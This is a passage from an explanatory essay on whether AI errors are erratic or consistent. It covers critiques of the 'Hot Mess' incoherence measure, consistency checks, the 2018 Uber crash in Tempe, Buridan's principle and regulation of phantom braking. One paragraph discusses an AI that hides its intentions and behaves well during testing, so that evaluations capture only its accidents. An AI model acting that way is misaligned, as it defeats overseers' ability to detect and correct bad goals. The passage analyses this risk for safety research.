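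A critic on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, suggested another explanation. On many questions, a short argument might plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

A model may also reason for longer on runs where its reasoning has already gone wrong. If extra reasoning caused error-incoherence, larger reasoning budgets should have increased it. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

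### A share can rise while errors fall

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, argues that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this definition. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1 but makes hardly any errors. The post argues that such a model could still pursue goals that conflict with people's interests.

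The refund agent's error-incoherence can rise as the agent improves. If it approves each valid claim with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*, its success rate. If the agent improves from 60 to 90 per cent, its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its variance from 0.24 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

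The logarithmic formula has the same problem in a stronger form, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found. When each run produces a single letter as its answer, error-incoherence is roughly

(share of runs that differ from the model's most common answer) / (share of runs that differ from the right answer)

If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the score is 1, the worst possible. A model that is right on eight runs out of nine therefore scores 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer on eight runs and the right answer on the other scores 0.125.

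The same thing happens over a whole test. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 50 questions out of 100, and gets each of the others right on 80 per cent of runs. It makes 60 mistakes per run on average, 10 of which differ from its usual answer. Its score is the share of mistakes that differ in this way, which is 10/60, or 0.17. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to 10 questions and gets each of the other 90 right on 90 per cent of runs. It makes 19 mistakes per run on average, 9 of which differ from its usual answer, so it scores 9/19, or 0.47. The larger model makes fewer mistakes and changes its answer slightly less often, but its score is nearly three times as high.

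Graham and colleagues then measured variation in the original data in four other ways, such as how often two runs disagreed. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families, and the science questions gave the same result. Larger models therefore varied less, even where variation made up a larger share of their remaining error. This undermines the claim about size more than the one about long reasoning, because the models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest, and lower accuracy on its own would tend to reduce their error-incoherence.

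Sohl-Dickstein, who also worked on the 2026 study, replied to the LessWrong post that AI companies work to reduce the total number of errors but not to change the mix, so it matters what kind of errors remain. He argued that a model with tiny bias and larger variance would be much safer because it wouldn't stray from its intended goal in the same direction each time. He also apologised for the hasty first version of the blog post, which the team revised to make clear that the measure concerns only the share of error.

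The reply is reasonable, but the study compared separate runs, and danger can also build up within a single run. For example, an agent that picked a different wrong goal each morning and pursued it skilfully all day would have high error-incoherence. The LessWrong post also criticises the study for assuming that AI does not hide its intentions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a system that did so would have high bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the system acts on its intentions, but if it behaved well during testing, its only measurable errors would be accidents.

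Graham and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in a more ordinary sense. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 short, clear questions, repeating each question 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time. A model that always took one position would score 1, and one that divided its answers evenly between two would score 2. The average was about 1.06. The researchers chose questions that ought to have a settled answer, so this result doesn't show that the models are consistent about everything.

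A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code scored about 2.4. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Researchers use models like this as stand-ins for AI with bad goals, but their instability may come from being trained on such a narrow set of examples. If so, it is weaker evidence for the hot-mess forecast. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training of two other models, which had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics, the models' consistency returned to normal.

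### Which kind of failure does more damage?

Small random errors tend to cancel out, while consistent ones add up. Suppose an airline's AI agent issues 10,000 refunds and overpays each by $10. The airline loses $100,000. If the agent instead overpays or underpays by $10 at random, the airline's net gain or loss will typically be around $1,000, because the total of random errors grows with the square root of their number. This is probably the best reason to fear an AI that consistently pursues a wrong goal more than one that errs erratically. A system whose mistakes push in different directions is less likely to cause any large change. But the cancelling helps the airline more than its customers, about half of whom are still underpaid by $10.

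Averaging several runs also doesn't help when an error is irreversible. If an agent deletes a customer's records on one run, other runs that leave them alone won't restore them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers of several runs cut the variance in proportion to the number of runs, as theory predicts, but they point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo an action and try again.

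An operator can take the vote before the agent acts. If each run independently has a 1 per cent chance of proposing to delete the records, and the software acts only when two runs agree, the chance of deletion falls to one in 10,000. A steady agent that is wrong about a case would propose the deletion both times, so the vote would not stop it. But requiring agreement also blocks correct actions. If the refund agent needed five approvals out of five, it would pay only 8 per cent of valid claims. The operator must also know in advance which steps are irreversible.

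Without such a check, the operator has to find faults by testing, and a short test can easily miss one that occurs at random. A consistent fault may be easier to find. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records only when the customer's name contains an apostrophe. One test with the name O'Brien reveals the fault, and a simple rule prevents it. But if nobody tests such a name, every running copy of the agent will delete the records of any customer who has one.

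A consistent fault can also affect every user of a system at once. If 1,000 offices use the same software and it fails every 29 February, each office has one bad day in 1,461, but they all have it on the same day. If the failures came just as often but at random in each office, more than three offices would rarely fail on the same day, and the others could take over their work.

The comparison changes if one failure is enough to cause a disaster. With *n* independent copies, each with a chance *q* of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 1,000 copies and a chance of one in 1,000, that is 63 per cent. If all the copies faced the same situation, a consistent fault that appears in one situation out of 1,000 would probably not cause a disaster. The erratic system is therefore safer when failures are dangerous only if many happen together, and more dangerous when a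 single failure could be catastrophic.

Attackers can exploit either kind of AI. They can repeat a request until an erratic model fails. A consistent weakness takes longer to find, but they can then exploit it every time, on every copy of the model.

### Inconsistency as evidence of error

The warning-sign view is strongest when applied to single answers. If five runs on the same refund claim split three to two, at least two decisions were wrong, and anyone can tell that without reading the refund policy.

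Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a way of testing AI when nobody knows the right answers. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, then check whether the model's answers fit that relationship. For example, a team can't be more likely to win a tournament than to survive its first round. If a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance under one wording and 30 per cent under another, at least one forecast must be 15 or more percentage points from the best estimate, whatever that is.

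Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, rates equivalent positions the same. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to who should win. The program rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 such positions, its ratings of the original and altered boards differed by more than 0.05 in about 20 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, then cut that chance to zero once Black had made the move.

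The program ran without any randomness, so these failures all came from sensitivity to the input, and repeating the same position would never have revealed them. GPT-4, the other main system tested, gave a similar result. Its forecasts for reworded versions of the same question differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5 per cent of cases. The researchers also repeated identical questions and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of these differences. An operator who wants to find errors should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat the question.

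Better systems will probably fail fewer of these checks. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, was already more consistent than GPT-3.5, which had large differences in 30.8 per cent of cases. Giving the chess program eight times as much search cut its failures by a factor of three to about seven. But the chess results also suggest that even systems far above human ability can fail some checks.

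Passing consistency checks proves little, because wrong answers can be consistent with one another. Making a system pass one check also may not fix other problems. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent of cases, but large differences between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

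### Consistent mistakes are harder to detect

Many error detectors run a model on the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign that the answer is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such detectors on steady errors, which it defined as cases where 15 random runs all gave the same wrong answer as the model's most likely response.

Each detector's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A leading method based on disagreement scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on scattered errors, depending on the model and the questions. On steady errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. Detectors that examined the model's internal calculations did better, but they also did worse on steady errors than on scattered ones.

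As models got larger, their scattered errors on science questions became much rarer, while steady errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that larger models fail more steadily on easy questions, and in 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, nearly all the best model's mistakes on easy questions were steady. As models get better at ordinary questions, operators will therefore learn less by asking the same question twice.

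Asking a different model may help catch steady errors. A larger model from another company made the same steady error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which a model with 14 billion parameters had made one. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve detection by combining signals from inside the model that gave the answer with signals from a second model that read it. But a second model is not always an independent check, because models from competing companies shared mistakes in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

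Developers often have a model check its own work, so they also need its judgments to agree with what it produced. This kind of consistency differs from giving the same answer on every run. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured it in ten models. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to solve its own question.

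The researchers compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for differences in medical knowledge. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect agreement roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake. This may be because a model that applies the same flawed idea when it writes and when it checks will approve its own errors.

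The evidence for this link is fairly weak. It comes from only ten models, and leaving out one of the twelve tests weakened the link considerably. A model that tends to say yes to everything could also score well on some of the tests without understanding anything. Within a single model, how often the model agreed with itself on a medical topic didn't predict how often it made mistakes on that topic.

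Even so, the result is evidence against using consistency to choose between models. It is also some evidence against the warning-sign view, though it concerns a different kind of consistency and covers mistakes in test cases rather than harm to real patients.

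## When is sudden or varied behaviour the right behaviour?

Making a machine steadier can make it more dangerous. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after software meant to prevent needless emergency stops delayed its braking for a second. Sudden changes of behaviour are sometimes necessary, and it is mathematically impossible for any design to remove all of them. In some jobs, such as suggesting ideas or guarding a building, people also want a machine to vary its behaviour.

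### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system. On the evening of 18 March 2018 it was travelling at about 44 mph, with a test operator in the driver's seat, when Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline based on the car's own records.

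| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
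| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Software needs an object's earlier positions to predict where it is heading. Each time Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The classifications that lasted long enough for a history to build up were wrong, so the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist would. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

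The car's classifications kept changing, but its speed and steering hardly did, so a passenger would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a crash would take braking of more than 7 metres per second squared, or jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over.

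Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. According to the Board's preliminary report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, Uber's cars did not use emergency braking under computer control, in order "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

The NTSB's final report says the system gave no alert until the pause was over, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it alerted the operator when the pause began. By the end of the pause, the car could not avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to slow only gradually in that situation, and not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

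### What braking could have done

Volvo had built its own automatic emergency brake into the car, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 of them the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking at a constant speed in a straight line, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

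A rough calculation, which is not the investigators', shows how much Uber's limits mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v*₀ has, after a distance *d*, a speed *v* given by

*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

If the car had braked at the full permitted 7 metres per second squared from the start, *v*² would have been 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22, or about 64. The car would have hit Herzberg at about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph.

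The jerk limit would have removed most of this benefit, so removing the one-second pause would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to its permitted maximum, and the car would have reached her in about 1.2 seconds, still travelling at roughly 35 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 35 mph has about four-fifths of the energy of one at 39 mph, while an impact at 18 mph has about a fifth.

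The calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly, which real brakes don't. An outside engineer reached a broadly similar result from the preliminary figures. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes Dr Humphreys's estimate that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds. After braking that hard for 1.3 seconds, the car would still have been a few metres short of Herzberg, so it would have hit her at less than 24 mph, if at all.

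### Fixing the perception or suppressing the action

The car could have stopped without hard braking if the software had predicted Herzberg's path across the road 2.5 seconds before impact. By the same rough calculation, the car was then about 48 metres away from her and needed about 42 metres to stop within both of Uber's limits.

The crash therefore shows that erratic perception can be deadly and that suppressing the resulting actions does not fix the perception. Action suppression reduced needless braking, but it did not make the classifications more stable, and it delayed the response to a real danger.

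Uber's later changes dealt with both problems. The software began to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. In the rough calculation, the higher jerk limit alone would have lowered the impact speed from 35 to about 24 mph if braking had begun at once.

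When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the system recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result doesn't show how often the cars would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

Uber was right to worry about false alarms, since needless hard braking has injured test drivers at other companies. The Board accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. But it objected that the pause, together with the lack of hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, removed layers of protection.

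How readily a car should brake depends on the harm each mistake would do. Braking does less expected harm than carrying on if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that a detected hazard is real, *H* is the harm of failing to brake for a real one, and *C* is the harm of braking for nothing. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 0.1 per cent. A car with poor sensors would then make many needless stops, and better perception is the only way to reduce them without failing to brake for more real pedestrians.

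The Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. In a police test, an officer driving on the same road at night could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Uber had used two people in each car until late 2017, when it switched to one.

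The Board also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's poor oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It did not list action suppression as a separate cause, but it found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous. Volvo's simulations suggest that prompt braking would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

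### Some decisions can't always be made in time

Better engineering could have prevented the crash in Tempe, but it can't remove every sudden change of behaviour. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) explains why with an old puzzle about a hungry ass that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

One bale is at position 0 and the other is at position 1. An ass that starts at a bale stays there. Lamport assumes that the ass obeys continuous physical laws, so a tiny change in where it starts causes only a tiny change in where it is at any given later time. Its position at that time therefore cannot jump from 0 to 1 as its starting position moves from one bale to the other. However much time passes, some starting positions must leave it between the bales, even after long enough for it to starve.

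Lamport concludes that nothing can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity. He applies this to a driver who stops at a railway crossing and must either cross ahead of the train or wait. A driver who arrives early enough will be across when the train comes, and one who arrives late enough will still be waiting. If the car's position when the train comes varies continuously with the driver's arrival time, some arrival time in between must leave the car on the track. In practice, that driver would start to cross and then hesitate, perhaps switching between the brake and the accelerator.

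Lamport argues that a rule to stop when in doubt doesn't avoid the problem, because the driver must still decide whether the case is doubtful, which is another choice of the same kind. In a later note on *Buridan's Principle*, he makes a similar objection to a proposal to settle very close elections by tossing a coin, since officials would still have to agree on whether the vote was close enough.

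Random disturbances don't remove the problem either. They make it almost impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but they are as likely to push a falling ball back towards the edge as to knock a balanced one off.

The principle assumes that physical systems are continuous, which no experiment can prove because every measurement has limited precision. Lamport admits that nobody knows whether such indecision causes real accidents. He suspects that some drivers hit telephone poles because they can't decide which way to go in time, but he offers no data.

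The clearest evidence comes from computers, where a circuit that checks whether another device has sent a signal must read a voltage as 0 or 1. If it checks while the voltage is changing, it may pass on a halfway value, which some parts of the computer treat as 0 and others as 1. Lamport thinks this probably caused regular failures in some early computers, perhaps once or twice a week.

Engineers solved the problem for practical purposes by giving the circuit more time, because the chance that it still hasn't settled falls exponentially. If one circuit in 1,000 hasn't settled after one unit of time, and each further unit cuts the chance by the same factor, only one in a billion hasn't settled after three.

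### Why rare indecision means sharp changes

The ass also shows that the less often a machine is left undecided, the more sharply it must respond to its input near the point where its choice changes. Suppose that after a minute only a millionth of the possible starting positions leave the ass undecided. Its final position must rise from 0 to 1 within that millionth, so somewhere the final position changes at least a million times as much as the starting position. This ratio is a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, which smoothness penalties are meant to keep small.

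The same conflict arises in another of Lamport's examples, where a car has to pass a tree in the middle of the road. In a simplified version, the car's centre must pass at least 1.5 metres to one side of the tree's centre. If the car starts *x* metres to the right of the tree's centre, its controller moves it *kx* metres further right, so it passes at a distance of (1 + *k*)*x*. The same rule moves it left if it starts on the left.

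Here *k* is the controller's Lipschitz constant. The car hits the tree whenever it starts within 50 centimetres of the tree's centre line if *k* is 2, but only when it starts within one centimetre if *k* is 149. A car that starts exactly on the line hits the tree no matter how large *k* is.

A program can avoid this by always going right when *x* is zero, but its response then jumps at that point. Sensor noise can turn the jump into jitter, with the car swerving back and forth as the readings cross back and forth over zero. Committing to one side prevents the swerving, much as real-time chunking commits a robot arm to part of its plan, but also delays a justified change of direction.

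Slowing down is often the best solution. Lamport points out that a car that can stop before reaching a tree need never hit it, although the driver might in theory wait there indefinitely. Being able to move up and down as well doesn't help if the vehicle can't stop. Lamport shows that when an aeroplane passes a balloon, some starting positions must lead to a collision if the aeroplane's course varies continuously with its starting position and it otherwise passes on the side it started from.

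When the software in Tempe changed its classifications, it was also choosing between separate options, such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", based on continuously varying sensor readings. Even a much better system will sometimes reclassify an object that is hard to identify. But a person's position doesn't jump when their classification changes, so the software had no need to discard that position. It could also have slowed the car a little while the classification was uncertain, which would have caused almost no delay if the object had turned out to be harmless.

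### Going round an obstacle

A motion planner takes a robot's starting position and goal and produces a continuous path between them. The planner is continuous if a slight change to the start or goal changes the path only slightly. In *Topological complexity of motion planning*, Farber (2001) proves that a continuous planner exists if and only if the space of all the robot's possible positions can be continuously shrunk to a point within itself.

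An empty rectangular floor can shrink to a point, because every position can slide straight towards the centre. A planner that always takes the straight line is continuous there. If a pillar stands in the middle, a loop of positions around it can't shrink to a point without passing through the pillar, so no continuous planner exists.

Suppose a continuous planner exists, and choose one starting position, A. The planner gives a path from A to every other position. Following all these paths backwards at the same time slides every position to A, and because the planner is continuous, nearby positions take similar paths. The whole space therefore shrinks to A. If the space can't shrink to a point, there can't be a continuous planner. Conversely, if it can, a continuous planner can send the robot along its start's path to that point and then along its goal's path backwards.

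The difficulty arises, for example, in a circular corridor around the pillar. If the goal is 179 degrees clockwise from the start, the shorter route is clockwise. If the goal is 181 degrees clockwise, the shorter route is 179 degrees anticlockwise, so moving the goal by two degrees sends the robot round the other side of the pillar.

Always going clockwise still leaves a jump in behaviour, but moves it to the starting point. A goal one degree clockwise from the start then needs a tiny movement, while a goal one degree anticlockwise needs almost a full lap.

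Farber also measures how many separate continuous rules a planner needs, which *A Motion Planning Algorithm in a Figure Eight Track* (2024) describes as roughly the minimum number of "continuous instructions" for the robot. An empty floor needs one and the circular corridor needs two. An arm of three bars that move freely in three dimensions needs seven, even without obstacles. Real joints often can't turn all the way round, which can reduce the number.

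Farber's theorem justifies only input sensitivity, where a small change in the start or goal produces a very different path. Each path is still continuous, and the planner can be repeatable. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a robot twitching along its path or taking different paths for the same start and goal.

Randomness can smooth out the jump, but only by adding variation between runs. Suppose the robot always goes clockwise to goals up to 170 degrees away and always anticlockwise to goals beyond 190 degrees, and in between the probability of going clockwise falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero. The probability is then 55 per cent for a goal at 179 degrees and 45 per cent for one at 181 degrees, but the robot may go clockwise on one trip and anticlockwise on the next trip to the same goal. A designer can therefore choose where the jump occurs, or replace it with variation between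 runs, but can't avoid both.

### When a model ignores too much

Training a model to ignore small changes in its input can also go too far. Changes to a picture that are too small to alter its meaning can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite mistake, in which a small change alters what a picture shows but the classifier's answer stays the same.

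In one example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into what people read as a 5, but models trained to resist small changes still classified it as a 3.

The researchers made such pictures automatically and by hand, then asked 40 people to label them. They tested a model mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87 per cent of the test digits correctly, even if someone changed the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

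On 100 automatically altered pictures within that limit, the model gave the original digit 96 per cent of the time, but its answers matched people's labels only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 pictures that one of the researchers had altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels only 12 per cent of the time, about as often as guesses would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep giving the original answer even when the alteration had made that answer wrong.

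An ordinary model, with no training to resist small changes, gave the same answer as people on 51 per cent of the automatically altered pictures that people read as a new digit, compared with 8 to 27 per cent for five more resistant models. Some of those five were tested on larger changes than their designers had intended them to resist. But when the researchers trained a series of models to resist larger and larger changes, the models also became worse at detecting changes that mattered.

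The number or size of changes to an image's pixels is a poor guide to whether its meaning has changed, and so is the number of changed words in a sentence. A model that ignored all one-word changes would book the same flight for "Friday evening" as for "Friday morning". It might still misunderstand "before noon on the last day of the working week", which means the same as "Friday morning" but shares almost no words with it.

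Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure of distance that always matches meaning is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled picture. No general smoothness rule can therefore replace an understanding of which differences matter.

Models can be insensitive to relevant changes even when they haven't been trained to resist small changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that ordinary image classifiers had this problem as well as being too sensitive to irrelevant changes. The researchers could change what almost any picture showed without changing the network's internal activity.

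This also means that reducing one fault doesn't always worsen the other. When Tramèr and colleagues added slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data, the resistant models agreed with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary model did. Rotating or shifting a digit slightly doesn't turn it into another digit, so the models learned to ignore a change that really is irrelevant.

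The experiments used small networks and simple pictures because MNIST was the only image collection on which researchers had made models strongly resistant. They don't show how often a language model trained for consistency would ignore an important word, but they show why developers should test for that mistake as well as for unwanted changes of answer.

### When people want variety

Some tasks go better when an agent's output varies from run to run. Suppose a marketing team asks an agent for a slogan five times, and each slogan has a 20 per cent chance of being good. An agent that always gives the same slogan has a 20 per cent chance of producing a good one. If the agent makes a fresh attempt each time, the chance that at least one of the five is good is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Variety helps here because the team can easily discard the bad slogans.

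Variation also helps a system learn. Suppose a hospital delivery robot takes ten minutes by one corridor and usually eight by another, but the first time it tried the faster one, a parked trolley held it up for 14 minutes. If the robot always picks the route with the best record, it will never use the faster corridor again, but if it occasionally tries the other route, it will soon learn which is usually faster.

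Rabanser and colleagues note that training an agent to be consistent could interfere with the exploration it needs to find new strategies. They add that an agent that knows several ways to do a task may cope better when something unexpected blocks one.

Being predictable can be a weakness against an opponent. Suppose a security robot can watch only one of two doors each night. The goods behind the north door are worth $3,000 and those behind the south door are worth $1,000. A thief who picks the unwatched door takes everything behind it. If the robot always watches the north door, a thief who learns this takes the $1,000 of goods behind the south door.

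The robot does better if it chooses at random and watches the north door with probability *q*. The thief can expect to take 3,000 × (1 − *q*) dollars by trying the north door, or 1,000 × *q* dollars by trying the south. These amounts are equal when *q* is 0.75. The thief then expects $750 at either door, which is less than a thief could take by knowing any fixed routine.

This variation is deliberate, and the robot's owner can test it. Over 100 nights the robot should watch the north door about 75 times, and a count far outside the range of 66 to 84 would suggest a fault. The owner can also record the random numbers and check later that the robot followed its instructions. The robot should still move smoothly and avoid startling the night staff, because only the thief needs to find its movements unpredictable.

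A lottery can also be the fairest way to decide who gets something scarce that can't be divided, such as a kidney. In all these cases, people have a reason to want the variation and can say how much they want. The airline has no such reason to let its refund agent give different answers to the same valid claim.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool should vary its ideas. They still recommend measuring consistency, but giving it more or less weight depending on how people will use the agent. An agent that writes code inside an automated system, for example, should usually produce the same output from the same input.

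By default, the overall consistency score is the average of three scores, for outcomes, steps taken and resources used. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 on these would average 0.6. If its users don't mind which steps it takes, they can leave out the second score, and the average rises to 0.75. An auditor who has to follow the agent's work could instead give the score for steps extra weight.

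They also argue that the standard should rise as an agent gets more freedom to act without human review. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if its decisions take effect before anyone sees them.

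## Do laws, standards and developers' rules fault erratic behaviour before anyone is hurt?

Many laws, standards and developers' rules fault erratic behaviour before anyone is hurt, but almost always because it might injure someone. In 2026 the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation into about 25,900 reports of Teslas braking for no clear reason. It required no recall, because there was little sign that the braking was dangerous. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they had driven into places where people were working, though there were far fewer incidents and these also hurt nobody. Only a few rules cover inconvenience or arbitrary treatment as well.

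### Driving badly without a crash

In Great Britain, dangerous driving is an offence even if no one is hurt. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is dangerous if it falls far below what is expected of a competent and careful driver and it would be obvious to such a driver that it risks injury or serious damage to property. Someone who overtakes on a blind bend can be guilty even if the road ahead turns out to be empty. The maximum sentence rises with the harm, from two years in prison for dangerous driving alone to five years if it causes serious injury and life if it causes death.

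The same Act makes it an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for others. The driving only has to inconvenience someone, even if it endangers nobody. Prosecutors' guidance gives braking without good cause as an example. This is close to the burden view, because drivers can be punished for the nuisance they cause other people. It doesn't support the wrong-in-itself view, because a driver who brakes for no reason on an empty road inconveniences nobody and so doesn't commit the offence.

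Traffic laws mostly assume a human driver, but some places have begun to adapt them. Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that in April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved rules that let police cite the company that owns a driverless car for the car's traffic violations.

California also controls which driverless cars may use its roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) says the DMV grants a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury". Regulators have given less weight to nuisance. According to the California State Assembly, San Francisco's transport authority asked the Commission in January 2023 to reject Waymo's plan to offer commercial rides across the city, citing emergency calls, blocked traffic and erratic driving. The Commission approved the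 expansion that August.

### Braking for no clear reason

American manufacturers must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not anyone has crashed. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating "phantom braking" in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints, none of which involved a crash or injury. The cars were using driver-assistance features, so the person at the wheel was responsible for the driving.

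The investigation lasted more than four years and closed in June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records that it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents, but still no crashes or injuries. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road and nothing ahead of them. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

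NHTSA found that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. A rough calculation shows why. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 metres per second squared, around half the limit Uber had set for its test car in Tempe. A driver following two seconds behind at 65 mph is about 58 metres back. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by only about four metres, though a tailgater would start with much less room.

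Reports had also fallen from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case without a recall, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed. It acknowledged that the braking was "concerning to the drivers" but did not treat that alone as a reason to act.

NHTSA's other investigations of unexpected braking involved injuries. The Honda cases concern automatic emergency brakes in ordinary cars, not automated driving.

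| Vehicles | Reports or events | Crashes | Injuries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed in 2026 without a recall |
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 | 10 | 4 | Recall, then closed in 2024 |
| Zoox robotaxis | 4 | 4 | 3 | Recall, then closed in 2025 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 complaints | 47 | 93 incidents | Fuller investigation from 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 8 | Fuller investigation |

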